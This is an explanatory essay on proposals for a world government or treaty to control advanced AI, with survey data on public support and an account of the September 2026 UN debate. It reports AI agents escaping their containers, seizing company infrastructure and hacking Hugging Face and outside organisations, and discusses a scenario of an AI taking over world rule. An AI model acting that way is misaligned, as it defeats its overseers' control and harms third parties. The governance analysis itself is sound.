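# World government for AI: why the public and politicians hold back, and the fear of global dictatorship

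## What does a world government for AI mean, and who proposes one?

A world government is a single political authority over all countries that can make binding law and enforce it. None has ever existed, but the idea is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts that Dante argued in the early fourteenth century for one emperor who would settle disputes between kings. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that Europe's princes form a permanent congress and jointly fight any member that defied it. Most modern advocates want a world federation, a looser arrangement in which the world government has limited powers and countries keep control of everything else. A federation would still reduce countries' sovereignty, their right to govern themselves without a higher authority.

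Advanced AI has given the idea of world government new advocates. Companies in several countries are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and some of the people doing the work fear that nobody will be able to control it. The argument is that if one country's mistake could harm everyone, somebody must have the power to prevent it. People disagree about who that should be. A few want a democratic world federation. Others prefer a treaty, an agreement between states that binds those who join and normally leaves enforcement to them. Still others fear that any authority strong enough to control AI everywhere would become a dictatorship that the people under it could not remove.

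### From shared standards to a federation

The proposals differ mainly in how much power they would move from national governments to an international body. Suppose Country A wants to build a data centre large enough to train a kind of AI that most other governments want to forbid. Who could stop it would depend on which proposal had been adopted.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope that the United States and China will now agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an essay in Foreign Affairs, he proposes a new international body that would set standards for AI, much as existing boards do for global finance. Governments decide for themselves whether to turn such standards into law. Foreign customers might avoid a company that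 ignored the standards, but only Country A could order the builders to stop.

A treaty would give other governments a legal complaint against Country A if it had signed. Each government could then decide for itself whether to impose sanctions or threaten something worse. A country that never signed has broken no promise, so advocates of a ban on superintelligence have had to consider how to deal with non-signatories. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, compares a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange in its notes, and says members must treat it "accordingly". Members would therefore have to stop the non-signatory themselves, by force if necessary.

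An international agency could add outside inspections. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but would leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. If inspectors found Country A's data centre, declared it a violation and were then expelled, other governments would have to decide how to respond. The IAEA reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto.

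The same statement suggested that major governments could set up a joint project into which many existing AI efforts would merge. States would hand over both the building and the supervision of the most advanced AI. The project's leverage over Country A would be mostly economic, since Country A could lose its share in the common data centre if it built its own. Without a ban on doing so and someone to enforce it, Country A could accept that loss and carry on.

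Only a world federation would have a body above Country A that could stop the work on its own authority. The World Federalist Movement, founded in 1947, wants such a federation to follow subsidiarity, the rule that the lowest level of government able to deal with a decision should make it. According to the *Annual Report 2025* of the movement and its Institute for Global Policy (WFM-IGP), global bodies would decide only what requires a global decision. Federalists also want the law to apply directly to individuals. Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, traces this principle from Hobbes and Hamilton to Bertrand Russell: a modern government arrests individual offenders, so it does not need to make war on whole communities. A federal court could order the company's directors to stop, and federal officers could arrest them if they refused, even if Country A's government objected.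 However, if Country A's army guarded the site, the federation would still face a war.

### The argument for a common enforcer

The case for putting an authority above the state has four premises.

1. The danger from advanced AI crosses borders.
2. Each state gains by racing, although all of them lose if all race.
3. States do not trust one another's promises to hold back.
4. Only a common authority with the power to enforce can make it safe to hold back.

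Federalists and treaty advocates agree that the danger crosses borders. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, argued that superintelligence built anywhere on Earth threatens people everywhere, so an agreement must cover the whole world. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also said that "AI does not stop at borders", in remarks reported by Common Dreams. Critics who regard AI as an ordinary technology disagree. OpenAI took the same view as these critics of the systems of 2023, whose risks it compared to those of other internet technologies. That comparison now looks weaker. In spring 2026, Trager recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) escaped their containers, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, the largest public store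 of AI models. Agents from other companies have hacked outside businesses and governments. These incidents show that one developer's failure can harm others, though none involved superintelligence.

The claim about racing describes a standard collective action problem. In a group of *n* states, a state that races gains *g* for itself and creates a danger that harms every state, itself included, by *d*. Each state does better by racing whenever *g* is greater than *d*, whatever the others do. If all of them race, each ends up with *g* − *nd*. When *nd* is greater than *g*, this is worse than the 0 each would get if all held back. With ten states, *g* = 5 and *d* = 1, each state does better by 4 if it races, but if all ten race, each ends up with −5.

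The people most afraid of superintelligence have a reason to deny this premise. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including the winner, then *d* is larger than *g* and racing is a mistake, so governments would need to be persuaded rather than policed. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes a version of this view, that on preventing an AI takeover "the interests of all the countries are aligned". But governments act on their own estimates of the danger, and one that thinks it has a fair chance of keeping control will still see a reason to race. The same article reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in 2026, said even developers who fear the technology are afraid to slow down, because a rival company or country could get ahead.

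Few people dispute that the United States and China distrust each other. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two countries to discuss loss of control over AI in September 2026 but expected no treaty to result. According to Jewish World Review, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

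Some opponents of agreements also rely on this distrust. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a research programme which keeps to a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it, so those who cheat gain an edge over those who comply. Suppose an enforcer catches a racing state with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *p*. Racing is no longer worthwhile only when *q* × *p* is greater than *g* − *d*. In the example above, an even chance of detection calls for a penalty of more than 8. If detection is close to impossible, no realistic penalty is enough, and a world government would be as ineffective as a treaty. OpenAI replied in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way". That seems right about Country A's building, which is hard to hide. It is much harder to establish what the computers inside are doing, and much of the dispute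 over enforcement stems from that difference.

Treaty advocates reject the federalists' last premise because they think states can punish violations themselves. Their view goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held in 1651 that individuals need a ruler over them, but that life among many separate states is not miserable enough to require a ruler over states, and that leagues between states are "profitable for the time they last". Another way to reject the premise is to let one or two great powers enforce the rules for everyone. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for a global AI authority, opposed this in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025), arguing that other states would refuse to obey very strict bans unless they had been full partners in writing them. The four premises support some kind of enforcer, but the case for a democratic one also needs this claim about consent.

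One can also accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. Rousseau thought Saint-Pierre's plan was perfectly rational, but he expected that only a revolution could bring it about and that the revolution might do more harm than the plan would prevent. Kant feared that a single world power would end in despotism. OpenAI wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

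### Guerreschi's coalition and Altman's convention

Guerreschi founded the Trustless Computing Association, a Geneva non-profit that works on secure digital communications, and through it began a campaign on AI in March 2023. The campaign took its model from a remark Altman made that same month. Guerreschi (2023) wrote in *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* that Altman had called for a global democratic constituent assembly for AI, like the convention that drew up the US Constitution in 1787. A constituent assembly is a body convened to write a constitution.

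Altman's words were much more modest. He spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman six days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he describes a "dream scenario" in which every person on Earth would deliberate about where to draw the boundaries for AI systems, in "something like the US Constitutional Convention", and agree on overall rules. OpenAI and other developers would then build systems that follow those rules, and countries and users could have their own versions within them. Altman called the process "impractical as stated" but said OpenAI was looking for something close to it. When Fridman asked whether the company could hand the matter over to humanity, Altman said no, because telling the UN to "go do this thing" would not work and OpenAI had to stay heavily involved. He was discussing how AI systems should behave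 and did not propose a treaty, an assembly of governments or a government. OpenAI's statement two months later went no further than inspectors and a possible joint project.

Guerreschi's own design went much further. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* (2024) aims for a "democratic, federal and expert-led" organisation of states for AI. Guerreschi's funding appeal, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, lists three parts: a safety agency to set and enforce global standards, a public laboratory to develop safe AI for the members, and a security agency to provide trustworthy computer systems to govern with. The cost of the laboratory grew from "$15+ billion" in the 2024 plan to several hundred billion dollars in the appeal. According to *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, the organisation would take only those powers that "cannot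 be reliably left to states". It would thus be a federation for AI alone, with authority over a member's data centres but not its schools or taxes.

The coalition takes its name from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, and Guerreschi blames vetoes for that plan's failure. *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* recommends a constituent assembly because it "can avoid any state having a veto". *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* proposes that as few as seven varied states begin the process and draw in dozens more. The assembly's charter would become binding once 65% of the participants had ratified it. The Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) asked for votes weighted by population and GDP. Its signatories included Richard Falk,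 an emeritus professor at Princeton, and Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister.

The American precedent is limited, because the nine ratifications that brought the US Constitution into force in 1788 bound only the states that had ratified, and Rhode Island stayed out until 1790. A similar rule prevents one state from blocking the charter but doesn't bind states that refuse to join, and a country that wants a forbidden data centre has a strong reason to refuse. Guerreschi's answer was the laboratory, which was meant to offer enough benefits to make joining worthwhile even before the United States and China came in. The plan called for three to seven states by December 2024 and 15 to 30 by November 2025. The coalition now has ten members, all non-governmental organisations.

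In January 2025 Guerreschi still opposed leaving the treaty to the United States and China. Even if their talks went well, he argued, outsiders could not judge the treaty's progress until the two had finished, and other states would then refuse to comply. Around the end of that year the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reported "a major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". It now tries to win over about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to seek a treaty with President Xi Jinping of China. A 356-page memo profiles them, including Vice President JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Elon Musk, Altman and Pope Leo XIV. Guerreschi explained the change in a 2026 appeal, writing that "it is all in the hands of two men" because even a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would not matter without the two powers.

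The "pivot" was less sudden than the word implies, since the coalition had always hoped to reach both presidents. Its earlier funding appeal had listed lack of superpower support first among the likely causes of failure. The pivot changed who would write the rules, but the coalition has not answered its own January 2025 objection that other countries would not obey rules made by the two powers. Guerreschi takes the fear of dictatorship seriously. The 2026 appeal says many people would "understandably" rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that turns authoritarian, and it refers readers to the memo for safeguards.

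The campaign is very small. It spends about $7,500 a month and reports about $70,000 in past funding, nearly all of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It says it made more than 85 contacts on a US tour in October 2025, held a round table in Washington in September 2026, and has working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" it has identified.

### The world federalists on AI

The World Federalist Movement (WFM-IGP) has world federation as its stated goal, but its requests on AI stop short of a federal authority. In a submission on the UN's Pact for the Future, which governments adopted in 2024, its working group on AI asked for a global framework "as a matter of urgency" and for a process to create one. During 2025 the group sent the UN recommendations on how to run its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it advised the Council of Europe on how to assess AI systems' effects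 on human rights. In November 2025 the movement's congress adopted policies supporting further global mechanisms, including some to manage AI, according to WFM-IGP's *World Federalist Congress promotes global governance measures* (2025). The working group also belongs to Guerreschi's coalition, which is now asking for a treaty led by two governments. The steps that the largest federalist network currently supports would leave decisions about Country A's data centre to Country A and its rivals.

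Part of the explanation is that the movement has few resources and can pay its programme director for less than one day a week. Doctrine probably matters too, since federalists have long treated courts and UN reforms as steps towards a federation.

Ira Straus, writing in the same tradition in November 2025, thought that this gradual route had failed and that AI might set up a world government itself. In this scenario, a sufficiently capable AI would rapidly improve itself and prevent rivals from emerging. Its rule could be a "totalitarian nightmare" or a "libertarian paradise", and Straus urged federalists to work out how humans might keep some autonomy under it. This would be government by an AI rather than a human government that controls AI. Straus presented the idea in a working paper, not as any organisation's position.

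## Do ordinary people oppose a world government?

Surveys suggest that most people don't oppose a world government if it is described as democratic or as dealing only with global problems. When the kind of government isn't specified, people in most of the countries surveyed reject the idea. Americans are the least receptive to it.

For a long time nobody had good evidence on whether ordinary people oppose a world government. James Yunker, an advocate of world government, wrote in 2011 that a large majority of the world's population rejects the idea, but he gave no data, and opponents made the same assumption. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this by surveying more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together hold 54% of the world's population. After a small American pilot in 2017, they surveyed Britain in 2018, six countries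 including the United States, China and India in 2019, and ten more in 2021.

### How the wording changes the answer

Each person saw one description of a world government, which a computer picked at random. There were four main versions:

- The unspecified version asked only about "the establishment of a world government".
- The democratic version added that the government should be democratic, with everyone in the world having a say through "free and fair elections" or some other form of participation.
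- The global-issues version gave the government "the right and the power" to deal with problems such as climate change, world poverty and international peace. National governments would keep control of everything that was not global.
- The full version combined the democratic and global-issues descriptions.

People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no middle option, though they could skip the question. Each person saw a version chosen at random, so the groups should have been alike otherwise, and any difference in support beyond sampling error comes from the wording. The table shows the share who expressed any level of support for each version, and the change from the unspecified version in percentage points.

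| Version | Support, countries weighted equally | Change | Support, weighted by population | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 48% | – | 58% | – |
| Democratic | 67% | +19 | 71% | +13 |
| Global issues | 66% | +18 | 69% | +11 |
| Full | 69% | +21 | 72% | +14 |

A narrow majority rejects the unspecified version when all countries are weighted equally, but a clear majority accepts it when they are weighted by population. China and India have about two-thirds of the combined population of the 17 countries, so the population-weighted result mostly reflects opinion there.

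With equal weights, strong opposition also fell, from 19% for the unspecified version to 9% for the full one, while strong support rose from 9% to 17%. In 2021 the researchers added two versions that used the COVID-19 pandemic as the example of a global issue. Support reached 64% for the COVID version and 72% for one that was also democratic, the highest for any version. Only respondents in the ten countries surveyed that year saw these versions, so the results are not strictly comparable with the rest.

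If the two descriptions had worked independently, the full version would have gained about 37 points and reached 85%, but it gained only 21. One possible reason is that both descriptions reassure the same people, who worry about a government with unlimited power and relax when they hear of any limit on it. Ghassim and Pauli had already suspected that the phrase "world government" alone would suggest a mighty institution that could abuse its power, as Kant had warned. The 19-point gain for the democratic version fits that idea, but the researchers didn't ask people what they were afraid of.

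It is also unclear which part of the global-issues version made the difference, because it both named three popular goals and promised that countries would keep control of their own affairs.

More importantly for the argument about dictatorship, respondents were told that the government would be democratic but weren't asked whether they believed it would stay that way. Someone could support the government described while expecting any real one to turn out worse. The 67% therefore shows that many people would like a democratic world government, but not that they would trust one.

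### Which countries are for it, and why

A majority supported the full version in every country except the United States. Support was highest in Egypt, at 82%, and was above 75% in India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea and Colombia. In Britain it was 64%. The lowest figures outside the United States were 58% in Argentina and 56% in Russia. Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries rejected the unspecified version.

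In the United States, 45% supported the full version and 55% opposed it, including 24% who opposed it strongly. Opposition to the unspecified version was about 15 points higher, at 70%, so the wording affected Americans' answers too. The American figures are less certain than the others because 31% of the sample gave no answer. Roughly 180 Americans answered the question about the full version, which implies a margin of error of at least seven points either way. True support for the full version could therefore be slightly above half, but support for the unspecified version could not.

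Support for the full version averaged 64% in the eight countries that Freedom House, a US organisation that grades political rights, rates as free, and 74% in the nine it rates as partly free or not free. Ghassim and Pauli's own summary, *New Oxford/Dublin research* on EJIL: Talk!, gives a much wider gap, 56% against 75%, because it weights countries by population. The United States has about half the people in the eight free countries, so American opposition accounts for much of the difference.

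Support was also lower in richer countries than in poorer ones (66% against 72%), and slightly lower in powerful countries than in weak ones (68% against 72%). The researchers suggest that people without political rights hope a world government would give them some, and that people in rich countries fear having to share their wealth.

These explanations are guesses, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence about wording, because the experiment could randomly assign the question people saw but not the country they lived in. The study covered only 17 countries, and freedom, wealth and power tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. When the researchers accounted for all the factors at once, the link between freedom and lower support was inconsistent for the democratic and global-issues versions of the question.

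### What happens when people can say "neither"

A newer and larger survey looks less encouraging for advocates. Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026) reports an online survey of 117,000 people in 101 countries, conducted in September 2025. The organisation, which campaigns for a world parliament, commissioned the survey from the polling company Nira Data. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed creating "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". Worldwide, 40% were in favour, 27% were against and 33% chose "neither support nor oppose".

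Support was lower than the roughly 69% who backed a full world government in the earlier experiment, partly because people could choose a neutral option. Among those who took a side, 60% supported the parliament, or 40 / (40 + 27). The table shows the same calculation for eight countries that appear in both surveys.

| Country | Full world government, 2018–2021: for | World parliament, 2025: for | Neutral | Against | For, among those who took a side |
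|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 82% | 43% | 40% | 17% | 72% |
| India | 80% | 47% | 22% | 31% | 60% |
| Turkey | 73% | 57% | 24% | 19% | 75% |
| China | 71% | 37% | 36% | 28% | 57% |
| France | 67% | 29% | 39% | 32% | 48% |
| Britain | 64% | 25% | 41% | 34% | 42% |
| Russia | 56% | 38% | 36% | 27% | 59% |
| United States | 45% | 27% | 38% | 35% | 43% |

If the 31% of Americans who skipped the earlier question count as neutral, that survey gives about 31% for, 38% against and 31% neutral, close to the 2025 result. The British results are much further apart. Support would rise from 25% to 64% only if nearly every neutral Briton were in favour. In India, even counting every neutral person as in favour would not close the gap. Something besides the neutral option must have lowered support, perhaps the wording, the people sampled or the passage of time.

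Democracy Without Borders sees the neutral answers as an opportunity, since few people have heard of a world parliament and earlier research found that people lean strongly towards such proposals when they can't choose a neutral option. But an opinion that people give only when they can't stay neutral is probably weak, and a campaign against the idea could change it as easily as a campaign for it. In Indonesia, where about 80% had backed the full world government, 52% were neutral about a parliament.

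Support was again weakest in free countries, where supporters outnumbered opponents by 4 points on average, compared with 16 in partly free countries and 17 in those that were not free. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 16 countries, all of them free. These included Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Australia, so the United States no longer looks like the only exception. Austria and Britain were more opposed than the United States. People in free countries may fear that authoritarian states would influence the parliament, but the survey didn't ask for reasons.

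Income divided people more than anything else the survey measured. People with above-average incomes opposed the parliament by 48% to 29%, while those with below-average incomes supported it by 43% to 20%. People with more education were also less supportive, and they made up more than half of the sample. The country results are adjusted only for age and gender, so they may understate support in places where the sample was better educated than the population.

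David Farrar, a New Zealand blogger, raised a different objection in *Who wants a world Parliament?* (2026). He wrote that people might answer differently if the parliament could overrule national governments, and asked whether it would have any power at all. The objection is fair, because a body that "handles" global issues could be anything from a debating chamber to a legislature. It applies less to Ghassim and Pauli, who described a world government with "the right and the power" to act. But they didn't tell people that it might act against their own country's wishes.

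Three other surveys support the view that more modest bodies meet less resistance. *Surveys*, a page by the UNPA Campaign, which advocates a UN parliamentary assembly, reports a 2023 YouGov poll in 15 countries in which 60% supported a world parliament able to address global issues and 22% opposed it. In a 2024 survey of 17 countries, 54% supported a parliamentary assembly at the UN and 11% opposed it. In a survey of 12 countries, 62% supported a network that would only inform national parliamentarians and collect their views, and 17% opposed it. The countries and questions differ, and a campaign chose which surveys to list, so the exact ranking of the proposals means little, but opposition in all three surveys was lower than the 27% against a world parliament in 2025.

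### Why Americans are more hostile

In 2013, 28% of American voters told Public Policy Polling that they believed a secretive elite was conspiring to rule the world through an authoritarian world government. A promise of free elections would do little to reassure these people, because they would expect conspirators to make one. But this belief can't explain most of the opposition. Even if all 28% rejected the unspecified world government in 2019, about 42% of Americans rejected it for other reasons.

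Others fear a world government for religious reasons. The Book of Revelation describes a beast with authority over every nation, and many American evangelicals take this as a prophecy of a world state under the Antichrist. In the *Left Behind* novels, which have sold more than 60 million copies, the Antichrist becomes Secretary-General of the UN and turns it into a world government. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 39% of American adults believed they were living in the end times.

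Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, brought this reading to the debate about AI. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist could win power by promising to save people from dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and that the result would be a single world state. Anyone who accepts this will be more alarmed by a persuasive case for world government than by a weak one. It is unclear how many people do accept it. Pew asked about the end times, not about world government, and Ghassim and Pauli did not test whether religion or belief in a conspiracy affected their results.

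They favour a third explanation, that Americans have the most to lose. The United States is the world's leading power and has a veto at the UN, and a world government would probably reduce its influence. Russians, who also have a veto, were among the least supportive. But China doesn't fit this theory. It ranks as the most powerful of the 17 countries on the index the researchers used, which gives a lot of weight to population, yet 71% of Chinese respondents supported the full version.

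Distrust of existing institutions may also contribute. In a poll for The Economist/YouGov (2026), 38% of Americans had very little confidence in the UN, but 37% said the same of the CIA and 32% of the Supreme Court. Americans who distrust the UN may distrust powerful institutions in general, in which case they would be unlikely to support a larger one.

American support for withdrawing from international affairs has also grown. In a Reagan Institute survey (2026), about 65% of Americans said the country would be better served by doing so and attending to problems at home, up 8 points from a year earlier. About 81% also agreed that American leadership and engagement abroad were essential for trade. At least 46% must have agreed with both statements, so the 65% figure does not measure committed isolationism.

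American opposition also varies between surveys. Ghassim and Pauli cite others in which most Americans supported "global democracy", or a "supranational organization" able to make binding decisions on global problems. Such an organisation would have much of the power of a world government, with a less frightening name.

### What people want done about AI

The public clearly wants more control over AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. About 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

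Support for an outright ban depends on the alternatives offered. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a September 2026 poll on a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Data for Progress, which ran the poll, found 68% of likely voters in favour, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% against. But when voters in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% the ban. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

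Public opinion is similar elsewhere. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 73% of Britons favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence, according to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on a Politico poll in September 2026, says support for a pause in six Western countries ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 30% and 40% wanted development to continue. Majorities in several of the countries accepted falling behind others if that meant a safer approach.

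This last result matters for the argument about racing, which assumes that governments fear losing their lead, because voters seem to fear it less. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most American voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the country's lead in AI. If that is right, a president who agreed to hold back might lose less support than is usually supposed. But accepting that risk doesn't mean voters would let foreigners write the rules.

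#### Treaties and international control

The polls contain much less about international control. The University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favour a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. This is encouraging for people who prefer a treaty to a world government, although a treaty on superintelligence would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the United States rather than armies.

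The best international evidence comes from an experiment in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026). In December 2025, the researchers showed more than 14,000 people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and worked at the national or international level, so the researchers could measure how much each feature mattered on its own.

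People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred international proposals to national ones, but only by about 3 points. This preference was strongest for military AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, but in the two countries that lead in AI, Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national regulation.

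The Chinese result is surprising, given that 71% had supported a world government to deal with global issues in a survey six years earlier. But that survey didn't mention AI or make people choose between national and international control. People may find it easier to support a world government in general than to give it power over an industry in which their own country is ahead.

Americans are more open to shared control of AI than the hostility to world government would suggest. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, ahead of private firms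 or the US government alone.

The same people also cared about national power. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and the same share rated their concern about China leading that highly. Those who cared more about American leadership were somewhat more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". So were those who thought it important to monitor AI, with each extra point on that scale raising the odds by about 23%. Perhaps they imagined a partnership led by the United States. The survey did not specify who would belong to it or whether it could give orders to a government.

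The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, also found that Americans trust international bodies, at least when scientists run them. The top choices to decide whether superhuman AI should be developed were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. But scientists who advise on whether to build an AI would be very different from a government that could arrest people for building it.

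#### Would people support a world government for AI?

None of these surveys included a question about a world government for AI. The people who want a world government for global problems and the people who want a ban on superintelligence may be largely different, so the results don't show that people want a world government to enforce the ban. In the United States, 45% support a full world government and 68% support the pause and ban, but as few as 13% of the population could support both. Even those who support both might prefer their own government to enforce the ban.

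The existing survey questions also leave out the hardest case, in which a world government has to close a forbidden data centre in the respondent's own country against the wishes of its government. A good experiment would ask some people about that case, describe the safeguards to others, and let everyone choose a treaty instead of a world government. Many people who now say they support a world government would probably choose the treaty, just as safety standards drew voters away from a ban.

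## Why do so few elected officials propose one?

Elected officials have little to gain by proposing a world government and a lot to lose. Their voters all live in one country, but the plan depends on other countries, which those voters can't influence. Many officials probably also think it's a bad idea. When governments argued about AI at the United Nations in September 2026, the leaders who wanted more control over AI asked for far less than a world government, and the United States rejected even that.

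### September 2026 at the United Nations

The debate followed a summer of accidents and warnings. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and on 8 September Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk supported it. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Trump called the threat to humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

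On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission urged companies to test their most advanced models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and urged governments to share reports of serious accidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call governments together when AI passed certain levels of capability.

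Some news reports made the appeal sound stronger than it was. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described a demand for "binding safety measures", but the leaders used "mandatory" only for tests that companies should run. The appeal is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Its organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown. Even so, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories.

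Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). He also announced that "super intelligence" would now be the official name for AI in general. He said that "there is no global government" and that there would be no global taxes while he was president.

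On 23 September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated the rejection at the Security Council. He accepted international dialogue but said it must not "drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). This was settled policy, as he had told the Council much the same in September 2025 (Digital Watch, *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*), and The Telegraph India reported similar words from him in New Delhi in February 2026.

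Altman and Amodei addressed the same meeting. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and for a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways for states to verify one another's compliance. Roytburg described the two men as asking for nearly the opposite of what Trump wanted. That is fair about international oversight, but none of the requests listed in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) would let an international body overrule a government.

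Trump then received President Xi in Washington. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by November, and agreed to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They announced no limits on what either country may build. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

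### What holds officials back

Even leaders who want international action on AI justify it by its benefits to their own citizens. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on Facebook that he signed the September appeal because Singapore wants to benefit from AI and the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Shared standards are easy to defend this way because each government keeps the final say. A politician who proposed a world government would have to tell voters that foreigners might sometimes outvote them. In the United States and Britain, more people oppose even a world parliament than support one. A world government would also weaken the politician's own office.

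However, voters can't be the whole explanation. Russia's leaders face no competitive elections, yet their representative told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

A government that gave up power over AI would also face the drawbacks before the benefits. It would have to explain lost business to its companies at once, but could never point to a disaster it had prevented. In early September the United States asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to regulate AI, arguing that regulation could harm American business, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried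 on regardless. He would rather see existing laws enforced now and executives threatened with prison.

The benefits of a world government look closer to people who expect a disaster soon. If Coxon is right that one could come by the end of the decade, a leader elected in 2026 could see the benefit before leaving office. Trump calls the danger a hoax, so he sees only the drawbacks.

The leading states would give up the most. Trump said after the summit that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. None of the five countries with a veto at the UN was among the first to sign the September appeal. Stubb argued that some safeguards would serve both the United States and China, and the accidents of 2026 support him, since several began at American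 companies. But a country that wants safeguards may still prefer to write its own.

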